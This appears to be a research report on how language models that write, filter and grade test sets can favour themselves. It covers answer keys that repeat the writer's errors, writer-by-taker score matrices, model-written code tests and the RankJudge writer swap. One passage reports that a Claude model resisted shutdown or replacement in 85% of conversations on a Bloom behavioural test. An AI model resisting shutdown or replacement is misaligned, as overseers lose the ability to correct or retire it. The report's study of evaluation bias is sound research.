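# Self-preference and circularity in test sets that language models write, filter and score

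## How a model-made test set is built, and how favouritism is measured

Researchers and developers compare language models by giving them tests. A test set is a collection of items, each consisting of a question or scenario and whatever a grader needs to score the response. Until recently, people wrote the items and worked out the right answers. Language models now do much of this work, and they often grade the responses too. If a model takes a test it made, its score may be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to its ability.

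Models appeal to test builders mainly because they are fast and cheap. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list thirteen ways in which model-based evaluation of search systems can go wrong in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, but they acknowledge that a model labels documents almost instantly, while human assessors need training, coordination and a lot of time. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, points out that hand-built tests of behaviour also lose their value after a long development, because their contents leak into the training data of newer models or those models become too capable for them. Public tests for narrow behaviours, such as whether a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, are also few and small. Models have written behavioural tests since 2022, but newer tools let researchers automate nearly the whole process.

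### One item, five roles

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, which Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher supplies a description of a behaviour and any example conversations, and models carry out the remaining steps. One of the four test sets published with the tool concerns delusional sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. For example, an item might involve a user who believes they can talk to their pet by telepathy.

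The writer is the model that produces the item. It reads the researcher's description of a behaviour, explains in its own words what the behaviour is and how it arises, and drafts a scenario that specifies the situation, the user's character, the tested model's system prompt, and how the behaviour might appear. In Bloom, the writing continues during the test. A model also plays the user for up to five turns and adapts to the replies, so no two tested models face exactly the same item.

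An arithmetic question comes with an answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. Whoever supplies the key is the key-maker. The telepathic pet example has no key in this strict sense. The researcher's definition of the behaviour, as the model has elaborated it, takes the key's place.

The test-taker is the model under evaluation, and it replies to the user. A judge, a model that grades or compares responses, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Transcripts that score 7 or above count as cases of the behaviour, and their share of all transcripts is the test-taker's result. The validity filter is the step that decides which items to keep. Bloom's judge can also score a transcript for being unrealistic or invalid, or for signs that the test-taker knew it was being tested, and researchers can drop transcripts that score high on these measures.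 Many other pipelines filter earlier, before any model takes the test.

In the published comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 did all the evaluator's work, from drafting scenarios to judging, and was also one of the models tested. Claude models had the lowest rates of bad behaviour overall, which could mean that they behaved better or that the judge was lenient. Yet Opus 4.1 showed self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement) in 85% of its conversations on that test, close to the highest rate of any model. That rate could be accurate, or Opus 4.1 might write scenarios that happen to provoke models like itself. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right in either case. Gupta and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 40 transcripts, and Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, 0.86. This is good evidence that it can tell bad transcripts from harmless ones,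 but slight, consistent leniency towards one developer's models would hardly affect a correlation over 40 mixed transcripts.

The choice of model for each role matters. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version of Bloom, has separate settings for the scenario writer, the model that plays the user, the test-taker and the judge, so one model can fill all four roles. The worked example in the documentation uses Claude models for everything except the test-taker, which is GPT-5 mini. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now maintains Petri, the related auditing tool into which Bloom has been integrated. Anthropic, which has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, handed it over so that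 outsiders would see its results as neutral. Independent maintenance makes the code easier to trust, but whoever runs the test still chooses the models.

The role of the model that writes the answer key is easier to see in a question-and-answer test. For *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 57,750 engineering questions, each together with its reference answer. GPT-5.1 rated a random tenth of them for quality. Seven models then answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions, and three judges from three developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, graded every response against the reference answer. GPT-5 came first with 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. OpenAI models therefore rated some of the questions, took the test and helped to grade it, although GPT-5 itself only took the test. Some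 judges were stricter than others, but each was about equally strict with all seven models, and the ranking was the same under every judge. I would call it favouritism only if a judge were stricter with some models than with others.

The panel looks fair by that standard, but all three judges marked against the same model-written answers, so their agreement is not evidence that those answers were right.

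### Why agreement between roles is weak evidence

Suppose one model writes a question, puts a wrong answer in the key, passes the item as valid, and later gives the same wrong answer as a test-taker. The model gains a mark for a mistake. A thought experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum page for *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* illustrates how this can happen even if the model has no preference for its own work. To grade an answer, a judge in effect answers the question again and compares, and two runs of one model will match more often than runs of two different models, just as one person's answers would match across two sittings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they share the error.

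*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement between judges. It used five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt, to make ten judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses on 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The measured correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent ones. If ρ were 1, any number of judges would be equivalent to one. The formula describes votes on the same question, so it applies only loosely to a writer, a filter and a judge, but shared errors weaken the evidence from their agreement too. Using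 models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence: among the strongest judges tested, those from different developers shared errors about as much as those from the same one. Naser and colleagues rely partly on agreement among leading models to estimate the risk of fabricated content in their test at 1.7%, so their estimate depends on the assumption that those models err separately.

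A model does not always agree with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, scores ranged from about 0 on one kind of test to 0.91 on another. In a clinical setting, models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This shows that self-agreement cannot stand in for correctness, though it is an association across ten models in one field.

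### Self-preference, self-bias and circularity

A judge model shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. A strong model may rank its own answer first simply because that answer is the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early tests for missing this distinction, and calls self-preference illegitimate only when accuracy cannot justify it. Judges do often favour their own text, and they can do so even when people wrote the test.

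A test result shows self-bias when a model scores or ranks higher on a test set it helped to make than its ability warrants. This can happen without a judge. For example, a multiple-choice test marked by a simple script will show self-bias if the answer key contains the test-taker's own errors. Older papers often use "self-bias" to mean what this report calls self-preference, so readers have to check which one an author means.

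In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) define self-bias as a model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-made test. The relative score is the model's score divided by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test, which removes most of the difference in difficulty between tests. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics, roughly a tenth of the reference models' average score, and 0.058 in language understanding. The weakness of this measure is its reliance on the human-made test. Some of the models had apparently seen its questions in training, which inflated their scores on it and made them seem to do badly on model-made tests by comparison.

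A test procedure is circular when the same model's judgement enters at several stages, so that agreement between the stages is not independent evidence. Dietz and colleagues describe circularity as a feedback loop between the evaluator and the system under test, and give an example from a 2024 shared evaluation of search systems. They reordered the systems' results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge relevance. Human assessment showed that the reordering improved the results, but scoring them with Umbrela overstated the improvement. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

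"Model family" can mean the models of one developer, which are easy to look up, or models linked by shared training or by training on each other's output, which are often not easy to look up. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a judge favours its family's output as well as its own, and such results depend on which meaning of "family" a study uses.

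### The writer-by-taker matrix

To look for self-bias, researchers can have several models write tests, then have each model take every test. The scores form a writer-by-taker matrix, with one row per test-taker and one column per writer. Here is a made-up example with two models.

| Test-taker | A's items | B's items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 72 |

A model's score on its own items minus its score on the other model's items reflects item difficulty as well as favouritism. A scores 80 on its own items and 70 on B's, a gap of +10, while B scores 72 on its own and 74 on A's, a gap of −2. A's items are easier for both models, which raises A's gap and lowers B's. Subtracting B's margin on A's items over B's items from A's margin removes this effect, giving (80 − 70) − (74 − 72) = 8. The positive result means that the models do better on their own items than ability and difficulty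 together predict, even though B's gap is negative.

One can also predict each score from the model's ability and the items' difficulty alone. The four scores average 74. A averages 75 across the two tests, one point above that, and A's items average 77, three points above, so the additive prediction for A on its own items is 74 + 1 + 3 = 78. B averages 73 and B's items average 71, so the prediction for B on its own items is 74 − 1 − 3 = 70. The actual scores are 80 and 72, which gives each own pairing a residual of +2. The other two pairings each have a residual of −2. Adding the two own-pairing residuals and subtracting the other two gives the contrast of 8.

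Raw gaps still appear in print. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had eight models write computer-science items and twelve take them, with families defined by developer. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on GPT-written items than on the rest, Qwen models 3.1 points lower on their own, and Claude 9.1 points lower. Zheng and colleagues warn that such gaps may only reflect harder items, and their own figures allow a rough check. The whole panel found Qwen's items about 4 points harder than the average of the other writers' items, so Qwen lost slightly less on them than one would expect, and its apparent disadvantage disappears. Claude's items were about 3 points harder, which leaves some 6 points unexplained, on just 243 responses. (The difficulty averages cover only items with mechanically checkable answers, so none of this is exact.)

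A measured effect may still be due to chance. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, works with matrices that cross writers with judges, but the same arithmetic applies here. Each cell's score is treated as the sum of an overall level, a row effect, a column effect, an extra term if the row and column are the same model, and noise. In a full matrix, the extra term equals the mean of the own pairings minus the mean of the others. In the example this is 76 − 72 = 4, half the contrast, so readers need to know which of the two a paper reports. To test the term, one reassigns which column counts as "own" for each row in every possible way and counts how often the term is at least as large as the original. Five models allow 120 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. Two models allow only two, so p cannot fall below 0.5 and the example could not reach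 significance on this test whatever its scores.

Collecting more responses per cell does not solve this problem. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Counting every choice as a separate observation made favouritism toward a model's own text look highly significant (z = 3.9), but a test that used whole cells as the unit gave p = 0.14. The cell was the proper unit because cells varied about four times as much as random sampling of choices would produce. Increasing the number of models from five to eight helped detect an effect of five percentage points about as much as increasing the choices per cell from 200 to 3,000.

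Even a large and clean matrix cannot reveal how good each model really is. The four scores in the example fit quite different stories about who gained from what:

| Assumed unfair gain | Scores without it: A on A's, A on B's, B on A's, B on B's | A's true lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points for A on its own items | 72, 70, 74, 72 | −2 |
| 4 points for each on its own items | 76, 70, 74, 68 | +2 |
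| 8 points for B on its own items | 80, 70, 74, 64 | +6 |

The corrected scores are perfectly additive under each explanation, and the matrix doesn't show which explanation is right. With more models, the pattern can suggest which model gains most, but determining the true scores requires outside information, such as a trustworthy human-made test.

The contrast also doesn't show why A does better on its own items. The answer key could repeat A's mistakes, the items could cover topics that A handles well, a filter could have dropped the items A gets wrong, or a judge could overrate A's phrasing. Separating these causes requires changing one role at a time. Yuan and colleagues kept human-written questions in one condition and took the labels from the model under test. In another, they kept the human labels and had the model reword the questions. Any rise in the model's relative score then comes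 from the one part that changed.

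## Answer keys that repeat the writer's mistakes

When a model writes a mistake into the answer key, it gains a mark by repeating that mistake, and any model that answers correctly loses one. The size of the writer's advantage over other models depends on three quantities.

### The size of the gain

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, r the chance that the writer repeats the wrong answer when it takes the test, and s the chance that another model gives that same wrong answer. Suppose the two models do equally well on the correctly keyed items, with accuracy a. Their scores are then:

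- writer: (1 − e)a + er
- other model: (1 − e)a + es

The (1 − e)a terms cancel, so the writer's lead is e(r − s). With e = 0.10, r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the lead is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6 points. In a test of 1,000 items, 100 have wrong keys. The writer scores 80 marks on them and the other model scores 20.

The two models in this example need not be equally good. If both get 90% of the correctly keyed items right, the writer scores 89% and the other model 83%. But on the 100 wrongly keyed items, the writer avoids the mistake in the key only 20 times, while the other model avoids it 80 times. If each model is right whenever it avoids the mistake, the writer's true score is 83% and the other model's is 89%, the reverse of their test scores.

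The writer's lead disappears if every model makes the same mistake equally often, because r and s are then equal. The wrong keys still give models credit for that mistake and penalise correct answers. The lead is largest when the writer repeats its mistakes consistently and few other models share them.

Models repeat many of their mistakes when asked the same question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's standard answer to each trivia or science question and randomly sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so. Most self-consistent errors were also particular to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated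 only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. If this holds for item-writing too, larger models will write fewer wrong keys but repeat a larger share of them when tested, so the advantage they get from matching their own wrong keys will shrink more slowly than their error rate. These models are small by current standards, though, and answering a trivia question is a different task from writing one.

Asking the writer to check its own key may not help either. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wrong keys in the example come from misconceptions that the writer always repeats, and 20 are slips that it never repeats. Checking corrects the slips, leaving 80 mistakes. The writer repeats all of them and the other model still matches a fifth, so the writer's lead grows slightly, to 0.08 × (1 − 0.2), or 6.4 points, even though the key has fewer errors.

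Yuan and colleagues prove a more general result. Take T models and one question, and let p_i(y) be the probability that model i answers y. If labels and answers are independent draws from these probabilities, the models' average agreement with their own labels exceeds their average agreement over all pairings of labeller and test-taker by

(1 / 2T²) × Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of models and all answers. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so models on average do at least as well under their own labels. The result doesn't hold for every single model. A model that answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time agrees with itself in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, but agrees with a model that always answers X in 60% of cases. An indecisive model can therefore do better under another model's key.

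### What Yuan and colleagues measured

The main measurement of self-bias covers seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test, using an existing pipeline in which the writer also corrects its own answers, and all seven took every test. Yuan and colleagues used MATH and MMLU-Pro, respectively, as the human-made tests for comparison. Self-bias is the gap between a model's scores on its own test and on the human-made one, after each score is divided by that test's reference average. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are differences between ratios, not percentage points. In mathematics, 0.103 would amount to about 6 points if the reference average on a model-made test were 60%, and about 8 points if it were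 80%.

Leaked questions from the human tests make self-bias look too low for some models. ConStat, a method for detecting such leaks, flagged QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B on both MATH and MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro. These results are not fully independent evidence, because ConStat predicts each model's score on the human test from its scores on synthetic tests and treats a score well above the prediction as a sign of leakage. A model whose synthetic test scores are unfairly low could therefore also be flagged.

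This problem does not affect the averages. The seven models that took the tests were also the reference models, and seven scores divided by their own average always average 1. The human test therefore contributes 1 to the average, whatever the models had memorised. The 0.103 means a model's score on its own mathematics test was, on average, 10.3% above the group's average for that test.

The averages could also be distorted because dividing by the reference average corrects for how hard a test is, but not for how widely it spreads the models' scores. Suppose a strong model writes a hard test, on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 30%. The weak model writes an easy test, on which the strong model scores 90% and the weak one 80%. The strong model's relative score on its own test is 60 ÷ 45 = 1.33, and the weak model's is 80 ÷ 85 = 0.94. These average 1.14, which would count as a self-bias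 of 0.14 even if both tests were fair. If the stronger of the seven models wrote the harder tests, this effect could explain part of the measured self-bias.

In later runs, Yuan and colleagues drew the reference models from a pool of 16. Self-bias was 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in commonsense reasoning. With a simpler writing pipeline, it was 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one pipeline or one small group of reference models. However, the human test no longer cancels out exactly in these runs.

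### Wrong keys, topics and style

To find out where self-bias comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time. To isolate the effect of wrong answer keys, they had the model being tested label human-written questions. To isolate the effect of style, they had it reword those questions. To isolate the effect of topic, they used questions the model had written itself, but had another model reword and label them.

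| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Share of sum | Language understanding | Share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Topic | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 100% | 0.0683 | 100% |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.1032 | | 0.0575 | |

The three parts add up to a third more than the directly measured self-bias in mathematics and a fifth more in language understanding, presumably because they overlap. For example, a model that writes about topics it knows well will also make fewer mistakes in the key. The percentages, including the 67% for wrong keys in mathematics, are shares of this larger sum. The wrong-key condition alone produces 89% of the directly measured self-bias in mathematics and 95% in language understanding.

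The wrong-key condition may also overstate what happens in a real model-made test, because the models labelled questions that people had written and may make more mistakes on those than on their own. On the models' own mathematics questions, OpenAI's o3-mini judged an average of 87.7% of the keys correct, with a range from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ-32B. That puts e at about 0.12.

The formula gives a rough check on whether wrong keys could explain so much. If the reference average on the mathematics tests is 75%, a self-bias of 0.103 puts the writer 7.7 points above that average. This is about 9 points above the mean of the other six models, because the average includes the writer's own score. For wrong keys to produce all 9 points, r would have to exceed s by 0.73. A difference that large is possible, and a smaller one would be enough if topic and style also contribute. Wrong keys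 could well be the largest cause, but the exact shares are not reliable.

In the topic condition, the other model was also o3-mini, which stood in for human annotators. It comes from the same developer as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and if it shares some of their mistakes, its labels will favour them. Part of the topic effect in the table would then also come from wrong keys. Shared mistakes would also make o3-mini overestimate the accuracy of their keys. It rated GPT-4o mini's keys slightly more accurate (91%) than those of the larger GPT-4o (89%), though the smaller model may have written easier questions. Only two of the seven models are affected and the topic figures are small, so wrong keys would very probably still rank first with human annotators.

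Answer keys written by people contain errors too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that test builders copied wrong labels unchanged from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) into newer tests. But none of the tested models wrote those keys, so there is no particular reason to expect one model to repeat the errors more than the others.

### Keys from calculations, programs and documents

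If the key rests only on a model's judgement, a score measures agreement with that model. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies small classifiers trained on model-made data. One model wrote and screened all the labels, so the paper notes that "accuracy here is agreement with that labeller". Test builders can avoid this by getting the answer another way, such as from a calculation or a program, but how much that helps depends on who wrote the calculation, the program or the question.

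Computing the answer key in software removes arithmetic errors, but a wrong formula still produces a wrong key. AtmosSci-Bench, a multiple-choice test of atmospheric science, uses a symbolic mathematics engine to generate many questions from each textbook problem. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited the 67 templates behind 670 of these questions and flagged 19 for defective keys, which affect every question made from those templates.

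The same audit shows how multiple choice hides wrong keys. Removing the defective templates raised models' accuracy by 6 to 18 points when they had to compute an answer without seeing options, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from four options. Models whose own result was far off often picked the nearest option, and a model choosing from a short list can be marked correct even when the key is wrong. A short list of options raises s in the formula. This narrows the writer's lead, but it also makes wrong keys harder to notice, because fewer good models appear to fail.

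Ran and colleagues took the answers for their own test of 436 problems from textbooks where they could. Otherwise, they required three leading models from different vendors to derive the same answer independently, and a person then checked it. They also made versions of the problems with new numbers and recomputed the answers, so that a memorised textbook answer would be marked wrong.

For a programming problem, the answer key is usually a set of tests, each with an input and an expected output. Test builders often get the outputs by running a reference program, so the outputs are only as correct as that program. *CodeAssay* (2026) cites an audit of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, that found 18 defects in 11% of the problems. If a model writes the reference program and misreads the problem, its misreading can affect every expected output, and running the program will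 not reveal it.

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk for new problems that have no human solution. A model first writes a slow program that tries every possibility, and faster programs from other models are kept only if they match its outputs on small inputs. For large inputs, the answer is the majority output of the remaining programs. If there is no majority, a model chooses between the two most common outputs or discards the input. On an existing human-curated dataset, 94.5% of the resulting tests were correct. The slow program is simple, which leaves little room for algorithmic errors, but it can't catch a misreading of the question that all the models share.

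OpenAI's o4-mini wrote most of the UniCode problems and came first on them at its highest setting, scoring 70.3% to GPT-5's 67.7%. Zheng, Lin and colleagues report that the ranking stayed consistent when other models wrote the problems. This is evidence against a large advantage for the model that writes the problems, but an advantage of one or two points could leave most of a ranking unchanged.

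Source documents help less when the writer has to reason from the text than when the text states the answer. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a model wrote multiple-choice questions for data science courses. Even after the researchers put the course materials in the prompt, a question about negative indices, which count from the end of a list, had no correct option. About two thirds of all the generated questions fell short of the researchers' aims, for various reasons.

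### Model-written tests of code

Code tests can be flawed in two ways. The answer key may give the wrong expected output, or the expected outputs may all be right but no input triggers the program's bug, so a wrong program passes. Either flaw would favour the model that wrote the tests if it made the same mistake in its programs as in its tests.

A model that can see a faulty program tends to repeat the program's mistake in the tests it writes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had models write tests to catch the faults. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty program, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, caught about 25%. The difference was significant for all five models. Neither the number of tests nor the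 share of code they ran explained the difference. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the others did, so the tests written after the code probably caught fewer faults because they more often expected the wrong output.

The detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to catch. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that models struggle to produce correct expected outputs. Even when models received a description of the correct behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, their tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

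None of this shows that a model is especially bad at noticing its own mistakes. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same tendency with real bugs from open-source Java projects. They had 11 models write tests from either the buggy or the repaired version of a piece of code. Models given the buggy version wrote significantly more tests that passed on the buggy code but failed on the repaired code. One function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents matched, but a bug made it return "false" when they were stored as different types, and the model wrote a test that required "false". The models were copying errors from code they were shown, whoever had written it. A model writing a test set normally never sees the test-takers' programs, so this effect matters mainly when it can still see its own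 faulty solution while writing the tests.

Missing inputs are a problem even when the expected outputs come from a correct program. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, uses model-generated inputs and gets the outputs by running a correct solution on them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a much lower rate for LiveCodeBench, 6.5% in a sample of 101. The samples differ, and the LeetCode figures leave out easy problems, so the overall rate is uncertain.

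Adding more tests of the same kind has limited value, for the same reason that adding similar judges does. If p is the average chance that one test catches a given fault, and ρ is the correlation between tests, Ma and colleagues estimate that the chance of catching the fault cannot exceed about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ), however many tests are added. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, that limit is about 89%.

Ma and colleagues also had three open-weight models write both the inputs and the outputs. The models' solutions passed these tests easily, and on problems from the contest site AtCoder they did much better on their own tests than on the official ones. This gap may not reflect self-bias, because the tests often caught fewer than 60% of known wrong solutions written by people, and tests this weak would let through many wrong programs from any source. In another of their results, tests built mainly from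 model-generated data missed more human-written bugs than model-written ones, which is the opposite of what self-bias would produce. Such tests do miss model-typical errors, but these results do not show that they miss them more than other errors.

A direct comparison needs to pair each test-writing model with each programming model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* leaves open whether a fresh conversation is enough or a different model is needed, and *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence. Four models repaired programs that had stopped working correctly after a software update, by choosing among prepared pieces of code. Before making its repairs, each model wrote test inputs from the update's release notes. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so a model could not put its own wrong answer in the key, only leave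 out an input that would have exposed the fault.

On the 21 tasks where every model wrote usable tests, a model's own tests let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs on average, and other models' tests let through 18.7%. Self-bias would have produced the opposite pattern. The ability of the test-writer seemed to matter more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna generally wrote the best tests, which let through 2.1% of qwen3.6's wrong repairs, compared with 23.4% for qwen3.6's own tests. Chen and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model and decided on the analysis after seeing their main results.

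## Questions that suit the model that wrote them

A model can have an advantage on a test it wrote even if every answer in the key is correct, because it also chose the topics and the style of the questions. Yuan and colleagues measured these effects separately in mathematics and found that topic and style each contributed about a quarter as much to the advantage as wrong answers in the key did. Other kinds of test give the writer more freedom, and the advantage on them can be much larger or disappear.

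### How a correct item can favour its writer

A model that writes a test question usually has to supply the answer too, so it tends to write questions it can answer. Suppose a subject has ten equally large topics, and models A and B have each mastered seven, five of them in common. On a test that covers all ten topics, both models score 70%. If A writes the test and covers only its own seven topics, A scores 100% and B scores 5/7, or 71%. The bias comes from the three topics that A left out, two of which B has mastered, even though each question is fair on its own.

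If A and B had mastered the same seven topics, both would score 100% on A's test. The test would then be too easy, but it would not favour A. Avoiding hard topics helps the model that wrote the test only if its gaps differ from those of the other models.

Source documents limit this kind of avoidance. In *IndustrialKnowEval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-Plus write four test questions on industrial knowledge from each of 12,151 passages of standards, papers and textbooks, using only the information in that passage. The model could not skip a passage that was difficult for it, but it could still choose which facts to ask about.

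A question's wording can also help the model that wrote it. If a sentence has two possible readings, that model is likely to pick the intended one. In a multiple-choice test, the model also invents the wrong options, and it may not choose them itself even if they mislead other models. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements in first-person video, treats phrasing, correct answers and wrong options as three separate risks, because Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the questions and took the test. The researchers limited it to filling in fixed templates and derived the right and wrong answers from annotations of the videos. Topic and wording can matter even without an answer key, as in the translation tests of *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), where the model writing the test may supply only a text to translate.

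In some items, the test-taker must find something the writer planted, such as a contradiction in a conversation. A model tends to construct contradictions in particular ways, and the same tendencies may affect where it looks for them. This could give it an advantage on items it wrote, even if it has no memory of them and doesn't recognize them as its own.

### Easier for the writer, or for every model

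Models may also write items that are easy for all models. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA for negation and DROP for reasoning about quantities. Both tests include small edits that change the right answer. In one example, a man loses nearly everything but keeps a guitar and a car, and in the edited passage he loses the guitar too. A model has to answer a question about the guitar correctly for both versions.

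The human-written originals are hard for models. OpenAI's o3-mini answered correctly on every version of a passage in only 46% of CondaQA groups, compared with 82% for people. Models scored higher on GPT-4-turbo's edits than on the human ones, and the models ranked differently on the two sets. Yet when language researchers compared the edits without regard to difficulty, they generally preferred GPT-4-turbo's because these followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues think this was because the edits were simpler. A test builder who checked only whether items were valid would therefore have chosen the easier test.

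GPT-4-turbo wrote all the questions, so this experiment cannot show whether it gained more than other models did. It is also an old model, and current models may write harder questions.

Model-written items are easier partly because models give away the answer. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested whether software could identify the subject of each of 62,899 documents that 25 models had written on assigned Library of Congress subjects. The name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of these documents, but in only 6% of comparable passages from human-written books. Deleting the words that named a document's subject, topics or genre lowered scores by about 3.4 points out of 100 on the model-written documents and 1.2 on the books. Deleting the same number of random words made almost no difference.

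Deleting the giveaway words hardly changed the ranking of the 21 classification methods (the rank correlation was 0.987). The words had made the test easier for all the methods by similar amounts. They could still favour some models in another test, because the models that write tests differ in how strongly they tend to use such words. An instruction not to use topic words as labels cut their appearance from 82% to 4% of documents for one writing model, but only from 62% to 23% for another.

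Model-written tests can still be hard. In *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 1,800 code-completion tasks, and the best of the nine models tested solved only 43.5%. Human reviewers had first rejected some candidate tasks, most often because the code was too perfect, like a textbook example, or because the task was too simple.

### Swapping the writer in RankJudge

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models have an advantage on questions they wrote. It tests how well models judge conversations, but each item has a fixed answer. An item consists of two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation contains a single planted flaw, such as the assistant contradicting an earlier answer or refusing a question that the document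 answers. The test-taker gets credit only if it correctly identifies the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw, and which of seven types of flaw it is.

The answer key comes from the instructions to the writer, which specify what type of flaw a conversation should contain and where. In the published test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also checked that each flaw had come out as planned. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after all the checks and exclusions. GPT-5.5 came second among the 21 test-takers.

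Tang and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write a second set, with documents from the same pool and the same prompts, checks and test-takers. The two writers' ranks changed a lot:

| Test-taker | Rank when GPT-5.5 writes | Rank when Opus 4.7 writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2nd | 7th |
| Opus 4.7 | 11th | 3rd |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st | 1st |

The order of the 19 models other than the two writers barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

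The second set is much smaller. Opus 4.7 wrote 150 pairs, and 131 passed the checks. Only 107 of those counted towards the ranking, because pairs that all models get right or all get wrong don't help to rank them. No person reviewed this set either. For the published set, Tang and colleagues removed 17 pairs that they found faulty on inspection, and then the 5% that were hardest for models.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain both moves. The other 19 models show how much ranks shift for unrelated reasons, and a correlation of 0.979 corresponds to a typical shift of about one place. The writers moved five and eight places, each in the direction expected from self-bias.

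Ranks do exaggerate GPT-5.5's fall. In the published test, the five models behind it were within 53 Elo points of each other, each with a margin of error of about 50 points, so any large loss would have dropped it several places. On the Elo scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of getting a pair right by ten. If the other models' ratings stayed the same, GPT-5.5 lost at least 170 points and Opus 4.7 gained about 200. A 200-point gain is a large advantage, enough to raise a model's success rate from 50% to 76% on pairs of medium difficulty.

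Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but a preference for its own text would not help a model here, because the same writer produced both the good and the bad conversation in every pair. Broad topic choice is also a poor explanation, because both writers worked from the same pool of documents. The remaining explanations are familiar wording and, probably more important, a shared idea of what each flaw looks like.

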